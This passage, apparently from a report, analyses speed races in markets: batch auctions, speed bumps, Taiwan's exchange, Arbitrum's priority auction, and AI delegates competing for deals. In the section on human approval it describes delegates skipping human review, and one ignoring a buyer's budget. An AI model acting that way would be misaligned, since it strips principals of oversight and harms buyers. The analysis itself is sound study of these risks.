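The totals match at $600.03, so 1,500 shares trade at that price. The buyer who would have paid $600.05 pays two cents less, and the seller who would have accepted $600.01 gets two cents more.

If the totals don't match, orders with better prices fill first, and among orders at the same price, those left over from earlier intervals go first. Orders from the same interval count as simultaneous, even if one arrived 99 milliseconds before another, and they share whatever is left in proportion to their size.

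In most intervals of this length, nobody trades. When a single investor wants a few shares, she buys them at the lowest price on offer, as in a continuous book, but must wait until the interval ends. The two designs differ most when public news prompts many computers to send orders at once.

### Why the design needs both parts

The first part, the interval, makes a small lead in speed almost worthless. Suppose a fast firm needs 100 microseconds to respond to news, a slow firm needs 200, and the exchange holds an auction every 100 milliseconds. If news arrives in the first 99.8 milliseconds, both firms can respond before the auction. If it arrives in the last 0.1 milliseconds, neither can. The fast firm's lead matters only when news arrives in the 0.1 milliseconds between, as Budish (2023) explains in *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions*. If news is equally likely at any moment, the share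 of news for which the lead matters is:

lead ÷ interval = 0.1 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000

In a continuous order book, the same lead matters for all public news, so the interval makes it matter one thousandth as often. A longer interval makes the lead matter even less often, but investors have to wait longer to trade.

| Interval between auctions | Share of news for which a 100-microsecond lead matters | Average wait for an order |
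|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 1 in 10 | 0.5 milliseconds |
| 10 milliseconds | 1 in 100 | 5 milliseconds |
| 100 milliseconds | 1 in 1,000 | 50 milliseconds |
| 5 seconds | 1 in 50,000 | 2.5 seconds |

If the news is a price from another market that holds its auctions at the same times, the lead doesn't matter, because everyone learns the price just after one auction and has almost a full interval to respond. But if New Jersey switched to batch auctions and Chicago kept its continuous book, news from Chicago could still arrive at any moment.

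The auction's single price protects a slow firm in the one case in a thousand when news arrives too late for it to cancel. Suppose the firm is offering 1,000 shares at $600.01 when news makes them worth $600.05. In a continuous book, the first sniper pays $600.01 a share and makes $40. In an auction, arriving early doesn't help, so the fast firms that want the shares have to outbid one another. They push the price up to about $600.05, which the slow firm receives because everyone trades at the clearing price. This works only if at least two fast firms compete, because a lone firm could bid $600.01 and keep the whole gain.

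Collecting orders over an interval would work less well without a single price. If the exchange collected orders for 100 milliseconds but processed them in order of arrival, snipers would still race to be first. If it processed them in random order, firms could still buy at stale prices and would have a reason to send many copies of each order to improve their odds. A single price also requires an interval, because an exchange that handles each order immediately never has two rival bids to compare.

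In the earlier numerical example, snipers took 9 ticks a minute, and investors paid for it through the spread. Batching would remove nearly all of the snipers' take. The spread would almost disappear too, but only because the Budish model has no other costs of posting quotes. The 17% cut in the cost of liquidity predicted from the London data is more realistic.

Budish also expects batching to make markets easier to run. Firms would have less reason to skip safety checks to save time, and exchanges would not fall behind during bursts of messages. On 15 October 2014, when US government bond prices suddenly surged, even an advanced matching engine fell 65 milliseconds behind.

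### The cost of waiting

Critics of batching object that it delays prices, because news that arrives just after one auction can't affect the price until the next. Aldridge concludes that batching replaces the cost of the arms race with the cost of delayed prices. She describes the total cost as U-shaped, because very short intervals between auctions leave some sniping and very long ones leave prices out of date.

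The best interval depends on how news arrives. In a model by Du and Zhu, which Aldridge summarizes, an exchange should hold auctions as often as news arrives if the news comes on a schedule. If it comes unpredictably, auctions should be much more frequent than news, so that traders can respond promptly. Fricke and Gerig calculated that the best interval for a typical share in the S&P 500 is a few seconds, according to Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Screening Buys a Second?*

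The objection is much stronger for an interval of several seconds than for one of 100 milliseconds. In London, the average FTSE 100 share had about one race a minute, which gives a rough idea of how often important public news arrives. An exchange would hold 600 auctions a minute with a 100-millisecond interval, but only 12 with a five-second interval.

The delay still matters for a market maker that wants to hedge. By the earlier formula, a $600 share typically moves by about 0.9 cents in 50 milliseconds, compared with 0.25 cents in the 4 milliseconds a microwave link needs. In 2.5 seconds, the average wait with a five-second interval, it moves by about 6 cents. A market maker would have to charge for this risk, which would offset some of the savings from batching.

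Jagannathan (2022), in *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, found that when a sequence of orders from a continuous market was matched in auctions one second apart, the trades and prices were nearly the same as under continuous trading. With auctions one minute apart, price crashes were much less severe. These results suggest that short intervals between auctions disrupt trading very little. But the orders were fixed in advance, so the results can't show whether market makers would offer better prices in response to batching.

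Several European exchanges hold periodic auctions alongside continuous trading. Aldridge reports that the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, found that 99.9% of the orders in these auctions were tied to reference prices set elsewhere. About 80% traded at the midpoint of the continuous market's spread. These auctions therefore provide little evidence of how well prices would form if the main market used batches.

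### Taiwan moved from batches to continuous trading

Taiwan had already used batch auctions for its main market. Its stock exchange cut the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to 5 in four steps between 2010 and 2014, and *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) found that the market worked better overall after the cuts. On 23 March 2020, the exchange switched to continuous trading. The exchange told the Taipei Times (2020) that it had been the only major market to hold such auctions throughout the trading day. It said continuous trading would be more efficient and give investors more information before they traded.

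Economists who studied the switch reached different conclusions. In *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko compared the change in Taiwan with changes over the same period in trading that had not switched. They found that liquidity providers lost more to better-informed or faster traders, and that trading became more expensive, although other parts of its cost fell. Providers also displayed fewer shares for sale or purchase. Trading volume rose, probably because of latency arbitrage.

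Lee, Riccò and Wang (2026) were more favourable to the switch, according to Aldridge. They found that medium-sized and small companies' shares became significantly more liquid, had prices that reflected information better, and earned unusually high returns. Large companies' prices became only slightly more efficient. Faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors lost more in the shares of smaller companies.

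Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) is even more positive, reporting narrower spreads, more stable prices and higher volume. The company is a large market maker with a direct interest in how exchanges handle orders. It counts the higher volume as a benefit, while Indriawan and his co-authors think much of it may be sniping.

The two academic studies partly agree. Both found signs that fast traders gained from the switch to continuous trading, and prices can adjust to news sooner even while liquidity providers lose more to faster traders. The studies' results for liquidity are harder to reconcile, though company size may partly explain the difference. If sniping mostly affects heavily traded shares, where traders have many related prices to react to, continuous trading could hurt the largest companies and help smaller ones whose investors had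 been waiting for each auction. The average effect would then depend on how much weight the researchers gave to each company.

The timing also makes the effect hard to measure. The switch happened early in the pandemic, after a sell-off that had cut the market's value by $340 billion in two weeks, according to the Taipei Times. Liquidity providers would have charged more then under any rule, so each estimate depends on which shares or markets the researchers used for comparison.

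Taiwan is also an imperfect test of the Budish proposal. Riccò and Wang describe the exchange's auctions as very similar to it, but the auctions were five seconds apart, 50 times the proposal's 100 milliseconds. Moving to continuous trading removed an average wait of 2.5 seconds but brought sniping back. Moving to 100-millisecond auctions would have removed nearly all of the wait without bringing back most of the sniping. Taiwan's data show that the shorter wait and the return of sniping can each matter, but they don't show whether continuous trading is better than a much faster batch auction.

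### Delays for everyone and delays for snipers

A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange adds on purpose before it processes an order. It is easier to introduce than a batch auction because the continuous book stays in place. Khapko and Zoican (2019), in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*, list several examples:

| Exchange | Country | Orders delayed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEX | United States | All | 350 microseconds |
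| NYSE American | United States | All | 350 microseconds |
| TSX Alpha | Canada | Those that take quotes | 1 to 3 milliseconds |
| Aequitas NEO | Canada | Those that take quotes | 3 to 9 milliseconds |
| Eurex | Germany | Those that take quotes | 1 or 3 milliseconds |

(A footnote by Capponi and Zhu gives the IEX delay as 350 milliseconds, a misprint that makes it a thousand times too long.)

IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds so that it can update the prices of some orders already on the exchange before a sniper reaches them. These orders have no fixed price and instead follow the midpoint of the best prices across the US market. Budish accepts that this eliminates sniping, but only for hidden orders that follow prices set elsewhere. Someone still has to post the visible quotes that those prices come from, and snipers can still race for them. A fixed delay for everyone doesn't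 change who wins that race, because it slows every order equally.

Delaying only the orders that take quotes gives the owner of a stale quote extra time to cancel it, but the owner has to use that time. In the London races, firms outside the leading six tried to cancel in less than 8% of the races for their own quotes. Some would have managed it with another millisecond or two, but others might not have noticed the news in time. A batch auction protects even an owner who does nothing, if at least two firms bid for the shares.

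The extra time can also hurt ordinary investors. Suppose an investor splits a large order between two exchanges, and one of them delays orders that take quotes. A market maker sees the first part trade on the other exchange and withdraws its offer before the second part gets through. This may be why Chen and her co-authors found that liquidity across the Canadian market got worse after TSX Alpha introduced its delay in 2015. Anderson and her co-authors found no effect on market-wide liquidity. Khapko and Zoican point out that TSX Alpha changed its fees at the same time, so the effect of the delay is hard to isolate.

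Regulators could also restrict or tax fast trading directly, but Budish argues that most such measures treat symptoms. A rule that quotes must stay in the book for a minimum time would probably make sniping worse, because traders couldn't withdraw stale quotes. A tax on cancellations would make posting quotes more expensive, since market makers have to cancel whenever prices move. A tax on every trade would reduce sniping, but it would have to be large to have much effect on the arms race, and investors would ultimately pay it.

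### An experiment with 56 students

Firms keep their spending on speed private, so Khapko and Zoican studied speed bumps in a laboratory at the University of Toronto. They recruited 56 students and put most of them in groups of three. In each round, a computer acting as market maker left a stale quote, and the first student to reach it won 100 coins. If the computer cancelled the quote first, nobody won. The students could spend up to 10 or 20 coins a round on a faster connection, and they kept whatever they didn't spend.

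Without investment, a student's order took five seconds on average to arrive, and so did the computer's cancellation. Arrival times were random, so in a group of three, each student had a 25% chance of winning if nobody invested. A fixed delay for the students alone reduced this chance:

chance with delay = chance without delay × e^(−delay in seconds ÷ 5)

A five-second delay multiplies the chance by about 0.37, to 9%. A student who buys speed therefore gains less from it. If the computer also waits five seconds, the students' chances and the value of speed don't change.

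| Type of delay | Share of available coins spent on speed |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Fixed, for everyone | 75% |
| Random, for everyone | 71% |
| Fixed, for students only | 60% |
| Random, for students only | 59% |

Delays for everyone had no statistically significant effect on the students' spending on speed. Delays that applied only to the students cut that spending by about a fifth, and longer delays cut it further. The students kept spending because they were racing one another as well as the computer. Khapko and Zoican's simple model predicted that random delays for everyone would increase spending, since a fast trader could profit when its rivals had longer delays. The data didn't confirm this.

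The experiment is better evidence for the model's logic than for the exact size of the effect. The students could never spend more than 20 coins each, while the prize was 100, and no new competitors could enter. The computer also left the same stale quote every round, whereas a real market maker could respond to a delay by offering better prices, which would benefit investors even if trading firms kept buying equipment.

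### Selling a head start

Arbitrum, a blockchain that processes transactions in batches before recording them on the larger Ethereum network, originally handled transactions in order of arrival, so traders raced by sending many copies of the same transaction. On 17 April 2025, Arbitrum began selling priority through an auction called Timeboost.

Once a minute, traders bid for use of an express lane during a later minute. Bidding closes 15 seconds before that minute starts. The bids are sealed, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. During the winner's minute, everyone else's transactions wait an extra 200 milliseconds, which is about 2,500 times the winner's average lead in the London races. The winner can resell access to the lane.

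Capponi and Zhu model the race as a contest in which a trader's chance of winning equals its share of all the copies sent. If N identical traders compete for a prize V, their combined spending on copies is:

total spending = V × (N − 1)/N

Six traders competing for a prize of 9 spend 7.5 in total and keep 1.5 between them. If one trader can buy a head start so long that nobody else has a chance, the others stop sending copies, and competition in the auction pushes its price up to nearly 9. A shorter head start leaves the others some chance, so some racing continues, but in the model total spending on the race still falls and the platform's income rises.

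To test this, Capponi and Zhu compared Arbitrum with four other blockchains (Optimism, Polygon, Base and Avalanche) for two months before and after the launch. They looked for transactions with the same sender, recipient, amount and instructions within two seconds, and counted every one after the first as a duplicate. Compared with the other networks, duplicates on Arbitrum fell by about 0.70 standard deviations, and revenue, which they measured as fees from failed duplicates plus auction payments, rose by a little over 0.7.

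The researchers' separate before-and-after estimates for Arbitrum alone are easier to interpret. By these estimates, duplicates fell by 36% to 44% and revenue rose by 81% to 136%, depending on which other market conditions were adjusted for. The smaller estimates are only weakly significant. Only one network adopted the auction, so something else that happened on Arbitrum that spring could have affected the results. Some duplicates may also have come from ordinary software retrying a transaction, though this would have happened on the other networks too.

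A few bidders may end up with most of the priority. Capponi and Zhu cite Messias and Ferreira Torres (2025), who found that use of the express lane was centralized and many transactions failed. In the model, the traders are identical and bid until the head start earns them no profit. If traders differed, and one could earn 9 from the lane while the next best could earn only 3, the better one would win every time, pay 3 and keep 6. Giving the head start to several traders at once might help. When there are many traders in the model, this can also reduce duplicates further and raise more revenue.

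Even a competitive auction for the head start doesn't protect the owner of a stale quote, who still loses to the winner. On a stock exchange, investors would therefore keep paying for sniping through the spread, but more of their money would go to the exchange and less into equipment.

### Why exchanges keep selling speed

US exchanges earn little from trades themselves. They charge each side about $0.0001 a share, according to figures from Budish, Lee and Shim cited by Budish, while fees for speed technology bring in more than $1 billion a year. Exchanges would have to handle 5 trillion shares to earn $1 billion from trading, at a combined $0.0002 a share. BATS, a US exchange company, earned more than 60% of its 2011 revenue from co-location and fast data feeds, according to its filing for a stock market listing, which Budish cites.

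Competition limits what exchanges can charge per trade more than what they can charge for fast connections. The same share trades on every US exchange, and traders can easily compare prices, so an exchange that charges more per trade loses business. But a firm that wants to snipe quotes on one exchange needs a fast connection to it, which only that exchange can sell.

In 2016, Budish listed the difficulty of getting traders to switch together as one reason exchanges had not adopted batch auctions. His later model with Lee and Shim suggests that the main obstacle is imitation by other exchanges. In the model, a single exchange that adopts batching attracts traders with better prices and makes a profit. If other exchanges copy it, competition drives trading fees down to cost and traders no longer need to buy speed, so none of the exchanges makes a profit.

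Suppose two exchanges each earn $500 million a year from selling speed. The first to adopt batching would earn $800 million a year until the other copied it. If copying took a year, the first exchange would gain $300 million that year and lose $500 million every year after. Both exchanges do better by keeping the continuous book, at investors' expense, as long as each expects the other to copy any change. Budish, Lee and Shim compare this to cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

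A new exchange would have no income from speed to lose, but it would have little time to recover its costs before others copied it. Regulation is another obstacle because, as Budish points out, the main US rules on share trading implicitly assume continuous trading. In 2014 the head of the SEC, Mary Jo White, said she was open to frequent batch auctions but wary of rules that prescribed the best trading speed. Her position left the decision to the exchanges.

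Some trading firms also have a reason to resist changing the rule. Budish argues that sniping costs most investors too little per trade for them to campaign against it, while the few firms that win most races have billions of dollars a year at stake. In his basic model, those firms make no profit and would lose nothing if the races ended. But real firms may profit because entry is difficult, and they own equipment that would lose much of its value.

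Speed bumps and priority auctions are easier for an exchange to accept. Khapko and Zoican note that exchanges introduce speed bumps to gain an advantage over competitors, and so design them for profit rather than to end the arms race. A priority auction also gives the exchange new income to replace what it earns from selling speed.

Budish thinks that legally requiring exchanges to use batch auctions would certainly work, but that a smaller push from regulators might be enough. His model predicts that if regulators could make it worthwhile for one exchange to adopt them first, traders would follow.

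## When AI delegates would face the same race

People may want fast AI delegates for the same reason that trading firms want fast machines. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers it plausible that personal AI assistants will bargain with one another at ever higher frequency, as each user looks for the best deal. It calls this high-frequency negotiation, by analogy with high-frequency trading. But fast bargaining isn't always a wasteful race. The Budish model produces such a race because its market meets five conditions, which other markets may not meet.

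### Five conditions

1. Rivals see the same opportunity at practically the same time.
2. The first to act takes most of it.
3. More speed does not make the opportunity any larger.
4. No one can safely stay slow.
5. No rule treats actions that arrive almost together as equal.

Rivals booking online can often see the same opportunity. When a consulate puts new visa appointments on its website, every delegate watching the site can see them. *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems* (Hakimov, Heller and colleagues, 2019) describes scalpers, firms that use software to book free appointments as soon as they appear and then sell them. Scalpers charged up to $500 for an appointment at the German consulates in Beirut, Tehran and Shanghai. By contrast, when a purchasing delegate needs a part that only its own company uses, rivals don't know about the need and aren't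 trying to reach the supplier first, so the delegate, like the analyst with her shipping records, doesn't have to hurry.

Even when everyone sees the opportunity, a race makes sense only if arriving first secures the deal. If a seller offers one second-hand machine at a fixed price, the first delegate to pay gets it. In bargaining, a quick agreement may not last. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) reports a tournament in which nine kinds of negotiation program bargained over freight prices on behalf of shippers and carriers. Agreed deals then went through a matching step, which could discard one in favour of a better deal found elsewhere. In such a market, a carrier that agrees a price within a second can still lose the job to one that offers a better price a minute later.

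Speed sometimes increases the total benefit to be shared. Tomašev and colleagues describe two assistants whose users want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. Booking faster can't create a second room, but if one user cares most about the beach and the other about public transport, assistants that exchange many offers may find an arrangement that suits both. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the extra computing power would then go towards reaching agreement. They also warn that the gains could be very unequal, since more capable assistants tend to negotiate better deals.

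Staying slow is safe mainly when demand is low. In laboratory tests by Hakimov and colleagues, scalpers entered a first-come-first-served booking system persistently and at a profit only when demand was high. Under those conditions, an applicant who checks by hand may find no appointments left, and then has to use a faster delegate or pay a scalper. If there are more appointments than applicants, someone who looks in the evening still gets one.

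The last condition depends on how a buyer or a website handles competing requests. A company that gives a job to the first bid below its price limit rewards a delegate for bidding a second earlier. A company that opens all its bids at noon on Friday does not, because it treats a bid from Tuesday the same as one from Friday morning.

Many sellers may never make this choice deliberately. Aldridge points out that new technical standards let AI agents connect to a seller's systems, pay and identify themselves, but none of them specifies who gets an item that several agents want. She proposes a method to fill this gap. A website with no other rule will probably serve whichever request arrives first, so delegates could end up in a race without anyone planning it.

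A market that meets only four of the five conditions may still have some racing. If speed creates value, for example, some spending on it is worthwhile, but rivals may still spend too much. However, a rule that treats nearly simultaneous actions as equal can end the race even when a market meets the other four conditions.

### Why obedient delegates still race

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI delegates can fail the people they act for, called their principals. In a failure of control, a delegate doesn't act in line with its principal's preferences. In a failure of cooperation, delegates produce a bad result together, even though each may serve its own principal well.

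In their mathematical model, each principal has one delegate, and only the delegates act. They call control perfect when a delegate has exactly its principal's preferences and always makes the best choice available, given what the others do. They prove that even under perfect control, the principals can lose almost everything at stake. This happens at the only equilibrium of some games with just two delegates and two choices each, where an equilibrium is a set of choices from which no delegate gains by changing its choice alone.

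A prisoner's dilemma over speed shows how this can happen. Suppose each principal gets 99 if both delegates are slow and 1 if both are fast. If only one is fast, its principal gets 100 and the other gets nothing. A faithful delegate chooses speed whatever its rival does, since 100 is better than 99 and 1 is better than nothing. Both principals end up with 1. Sourbut and colleagues measure the loss by dividing the fall in the principals' average payoff by the gap between everyone's best and everyone's worst payoff:

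(99 − 1) ÷ (100 − 0) = 98%

For the two trading firms that earned 4.5 ticks each when both were slow and 3 when both were fast, the same measure gives (4.5 − 3) ÷ (7.5 − 0), or 20%. The size of the loss depends on the payoffs, but perfectly obedient delegates race in both games.

A delegate that stayed slow out of concern for the other principal would leave its own principal with nothing, and would probably be replaced. But if the same two principals deal with each other every week, a delegate may serve its own principal best by holding back for as long as its rival does. This restraint is harder to sustain when there are many rivals, or when they are strangers who may never meet again.

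Sourbut and colleagues measure how well delegates overcome their conflicting interests through commitments, communication or shared rules. In simulations with randomly generated games, principals did better as this ability and control improved. In the small games they show, matching preferences mattered more than ability, but these games were not modelled on speed races.

### Human approval as a delay

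An AI delegate that must ask a person before it signs a contract is slower than one that can sign without asking. A person can take minutes or hours to read a contract, so removing the approval step can save far more time than buying a faster computer, and it requires no new equipment.

In a hypothetical example, two sellers' delegates compete for a contract worth 100, which goes to the first acceptable offer. If both sellers review their offers, or neither does, each has an even chance of winning. A seller that skips review always beats one that doesn't, but its delegate may promise something the seller can't deliver. This risk adds an expected loss of 25 if the seller wins.

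| One seller's expected profit | Rival reviews | Rival skips review |
|---|---|---|
| Seller reviews | 50 | 0 |
| Seller skips review | 75 | 37.5 |

A seller earns more by skipping review, whatever its rival does. So both skip it, and each expects 37.5 instead of the 50 it would expect if both reviewed. The waste here comes from mistakes that reviewers would have caught, which cost 25 per contract, whereas in the trading race it comes from spending on equipment.

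The result changes if mistakes are expensive enough. If its rival reviews, a seller gains by skipping only if the expected loss is below 50. That limit rises to 100 if the rival skips, because a seller that reviews is then certain to lose the contract. With an expected loss of 60, each seller does best by doing what it expects the other to do.

More competition makes careful review harder to sustain. If ten sellers all review, each expects to gain only 10, so any one seller does better by skipping review unless the expected loss from doing so is at least 90. Skipping is also more tempting if part of the harm falls on the buyer, because the seller then counts only its own share.

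*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) identifies a risk that an AI delegate will ignore a buyer's budget and complete a purchase the buyer can't afford.

In the example, the reviewer catches the mistakes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue from earlier research on automation that real reviewers often won't. People who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, and long use of automated systems weakens the skills they need to spot errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that review can become reflexive long before anything visibly fails. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) says that time pressure can make reviews worse. A race would increase that pressure.

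A seller might therefore keep the approval step but give the reviewer ten seconds instead of an hour. Suppose a ten-second review is fast enough to beat a careful rival and lowers the expected loss from 25 to 20. The seller then expects a payoff of 80 against a careful rival, and can still tell customers that a person approves every offer.

Principals can avoid some of the delay by setting limits in advance. *Agent-Native Applications* describes systems that do routine work without review as long as they stay within declared limits. If such limits cut the expected loss in the example from 25 to 10 without slowing the delegates, two sellers using them would each expect 45, more than 37.5. But someone has to think of a mistake before setting a limit that prevents it, and Mitchell and colleagues note that nobody can list in advance every way a flexible agent might fail.

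### Deadlines, sealed offers and lotteries

The buyer in the example could end the race by collecting offers until noon the next day and then opening them together. If both sellers still had an even chance of winning, a seller that reviewed would expect 50 and one that skipped the review would expect 37.5, whatever the other did, so both would review.

A batch auction on a stock exchange uses the same idea, but an interval of 100 milliseconds is only long enough for slower computers to respond. Delegates that need human approval may need hours. That is reasonable for a building contract but not for a delivery that has to leave in ten minutes. The buyer can often choose the rule for its own contract, which an investor on a stock exchange cannot do.

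The offers also have to stay sealed until the deadline. In *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions*, Roth and Ockenfels compared 480 online auctions that ended between October 1999 and January 2000. eBay auctions ended at a fixed time, while Amazon extended its auctions until ten minutes had passed without a bid. On both sites, bidders could see the current price and respond to one another.

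Bidders submitted a much larger share of their bids in the closing seconds on eBay than on Amazon, where late bids extended the auction. More experienced bidders also bid later on eBay but earlier on Amazon. A bid in the last second gives rivals no time to answer, so a fixed deadline with visible offers encourages bidders to race at the end. The two sites differed in size and customers, but in *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions*, Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005) found in controlled experiments that the ending rules alone could produce the difference. AI delegates could also bid under Amazon's rule without racing if each extension gave a person enough time to approve a new bid.

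When a good has no price to decide who gets it, a lottery can decide instead. Scalpers currently book consulate appointments under false names, then cancel each booking and immediately rebook it under a customer's name. Hakimov and colleagues propose that the consulate collect applications for a day and draw lots if there are too few appointments. Cancelled appointments would go into the next day's draw, so scalpers couldn't pass them on to customers.

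Under the lottery in the laboratory, fewer than 20% of scalpers still entered the market in the final round, and they made no profit. Applicants were better off with the lottery than with first come, first served, whether demand was high or low.

The lottery works only if the consulate checks identities. Otherwise scalpers could enter thousands of false names and sell any appointments they won. The American Economic Association's research summary *Black market for appointments* (2021) notes that the method probably wouldn't work for major concerts and sporting events, because checking everyone's identity is too much trouble. A lottery among AI delegates would face the same problem, since one person could run a thousand of them. It would have to give each principal one chance, however many delegates that principal used.

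Alqithami (2026), in *Latency-Aware Resource Allocation over Heterogeneous Networks*, proposes an auction that adjusts for distance instead of making nearby bidders wait. It reduces each bid according to how long before the closing time it could have arrived:

adjusted bid = bid × e^(−λ × spare time)

The organizer chooses λ, which sets how much spare time lowers a bid. If λ is 0.001 per millisecond, a bid of 100 with 20 milliseconds to spare counts as 98.0 and a bid of 99 with 5 milliseconds to spare counts as 98.5, so the more distant bidder wins. The item then goes to someone who values it slightly less, but in Alqithami's simulations of satellite and internet networks this lost less than half a per cent of the achievable value. The method needs trusted measurements of delays that bidders can't control. It therefore suits network delays better than delays for human approval, which a principal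 can make as long as they like.

### Promises between delegates

If no buyer or website sets such a rule, the rivals could agree to slow down. In the trading model, any firm can gain by breaking such an agreement. Delegates may make the agreement harder to break, because their instructions are software that others could inspect. Each seller in the example could program its delegate to wait for human review only if the other delegate's program contains the same instruction. A seller that removed the instruction would then face a rival that also skipped review, and would expect 37.5 instead of 50.

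Game theorists have proved general results of this kind, called folk theorems, and *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) summarizes them. With the right commitments, players can reach any feasible result that gives each of them at least what it could guarantee itself alone. In the example, a seller can guarantee itself 37.5 by skipping review, so an agreement worth 50 to each is possible. The sellers could also reach a lopsided agreement in which both review three contracts out of four and only the first seller may skip review on the fourth. The first seller would then expect 56.25 per contract and the second 37.5.

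The sellers still have to choose among these agreements. That is easier if they agree on what would happen without one, as they do in a prisoner's dilemma. Sauerberg and Oesterheld contrast the prisoner's dilemma with the game of Chicken. Suppose two delegates are dividing up a joint project, and each can press for the better share or give way. If only one presses, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both give way, they get 3 each, and if both press, they lose 9 each. Tossing a coin to decide who gives way would get each of them 3 on average. But if each expects the other to give way, each expects to get 5 and rejects the coin toss.

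Sauerberg and Oesterheld study safe Pareto improvements, agreements that leave both sides at least as well off as the original contest would have, however it would have gone. The players commit in advance to turn each result into a better one, then make the same choices as before, but only as symbolic moves.

In their example, the second player can also concede completely, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would never do this without a payment. But if the first player promises to pay it 3 afterwards, the players end up with 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. Similar payments improve two of the other results, and a lottery between a clash and a compromise improves the worst one.

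| Symbolic moves | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Both press | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first presses | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second presses | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both give way | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons as before to press or give way, and they don't need to agree on who would have won. In a speed contest, an agreement like this would make losing less painful without ending the contest. It would also halve the difference between winning and losing, giving principals less reason to pay for faster delegates.

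The agreement can also be built into the delegates' programs. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that work out what they would normally do and, if the result would be wasteful, replace that result with one that is better for everyone.

All these results depend on commitments being kept, and a delegate can bind only its own actions. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports experiments in which people bargained more fairly through a programmed agent, apparently because they couldn't change course during the game. Outside the laboratory, a principal could reprogram the delegate before the next contract, or run a second delegate that isn't bound by the first one's commitments.

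Trading firms also use software, and in principle they could let one another inspect it. But a firm's lead over its rivals comes largely from equipment, and a firm whose program is committed to waiting can still buy a faster radio link. Commitments between delegates are therefore more promising when the lead comes from how a delegate is instructed, such as being told to skip human review.

Newcomers are a problem for both. If a third seller that has promised nothing enters and skips review, it expects 75 while the two careful sellers get nothing. The careful sellers could program their delegates to review only if every bidder does, but then one newcomer that skips review is enough to end the reviews. The buyer could prevent this by accepting offers only from delegates that have made the commitment.

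Rivals can also pay each other to give way. In the accommodation example from Tomašev and colleagues, one assistant might give up the room for a payment. Suppose the room is worth 80 to one user and 50 to the other. If they race with even chances, they can expect 40 and 25 on average. If the first user gets the room and pays the second 30, they end up with 50 and 30, so both are better off. But such payments also give people a reason to pretend they want a room, just as scalpers book appointments they don't need.

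An agreement that benefits the rivals may harm everyone else. If sellers' delegates can promise one another to wait for human review, they can also promise to keep their prices high. A buyer who welcomed the promise to wait would have to make sure that the delegates had not also agreed on prices.

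## AI agents that already compete on speed

Many AI delegates now run on large language models, AI systems trained to produce text. Researchers have tested these delegates in simulated markets and, in one case, a small real one. The experiments show how much a delegate can gain by acting first, but they provide much less evidence about whether anyone is paying to be first.

### The first offer usually wins

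*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, describes a simulated market in which AI agents act for both customers and businesses. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves a particular dish and has outdoor seating. It searches a list of businesses, asks them about prices and amenities, receives formal offers and pays for one. Its instructions are to meet every requirement at the lowest price. In a second version, the businesses are contractors.

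The researchers tested whether the order in which offers arrived affected the choice. Customers' delegates chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. A blog post about the study, Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), gives these shares:

| Model | First offer | Second offer | Third offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
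| Qwen3-4b (Alibaba) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20b (OpenAI) | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

A sixth model, Qwen3-14b, didn't choose any of the offers.

Bansal and his co-authors report that responding first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The advantage was smaller for GPT-4.1, which chose the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third's 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. The exact ratios probably rest on few purchases, because all these shares are multiples of one fifteenth, as they would be if each model made 15 purchases. If so, Gemini bought from the third contractor only once, and switching one purchase from the first contractor to the third would have cut its ratio from 13 to 6. But every model that bought anything strongly preferred the first offer, so the preference is unlikely to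 be chance.

The study calls this an advantage of speed over quality, but its description of the test doesn't mention any difference in quality or price between the offers. If the offers were equally good, a delegate lost nothing by taking the first one.

In the same market, delegates using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result for customers when they started with the three best matches. They did better than a random choice among businesses that met every requirement. A delegate that took the first suitable offer would do no better than random, unless the cheaper businesses happened to answer first. These delegates probably compared prices while exchanging messages, before any formal offer arrived.

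However, customers did worse when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three. Their total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues hypothesize that a delegate with a long list contacts more unsuitable businesses, so the early offers it receives are more likely to be bad, and it accepts one of them.

If delegates buy this way, businesses have a strong reason to pay for speed. Suppose three restaurants compete for 300 orders a day, each order brings $5 of profit, and delegates take the first offer 90% of the time. At equal speed, each restaurant gets 100 orders and earns $500. A restaurant that always answers first gets 270 orders and earns $1,350, so it would pay up to $850 a day for its lead. Once the other two buy the same speed, each restaurant earns $500 again, minus what it spent on speed.

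Businesses in the simulated market could not buy faster systems, so this spending was not observed there. Neither the businesses nor the customers learned from earlier sales. The experiment shows that responding faster is an advantage, but the "arms race for response speed" that Bansal and his co-authors warn about is a prediction.

### Customers can change the rule

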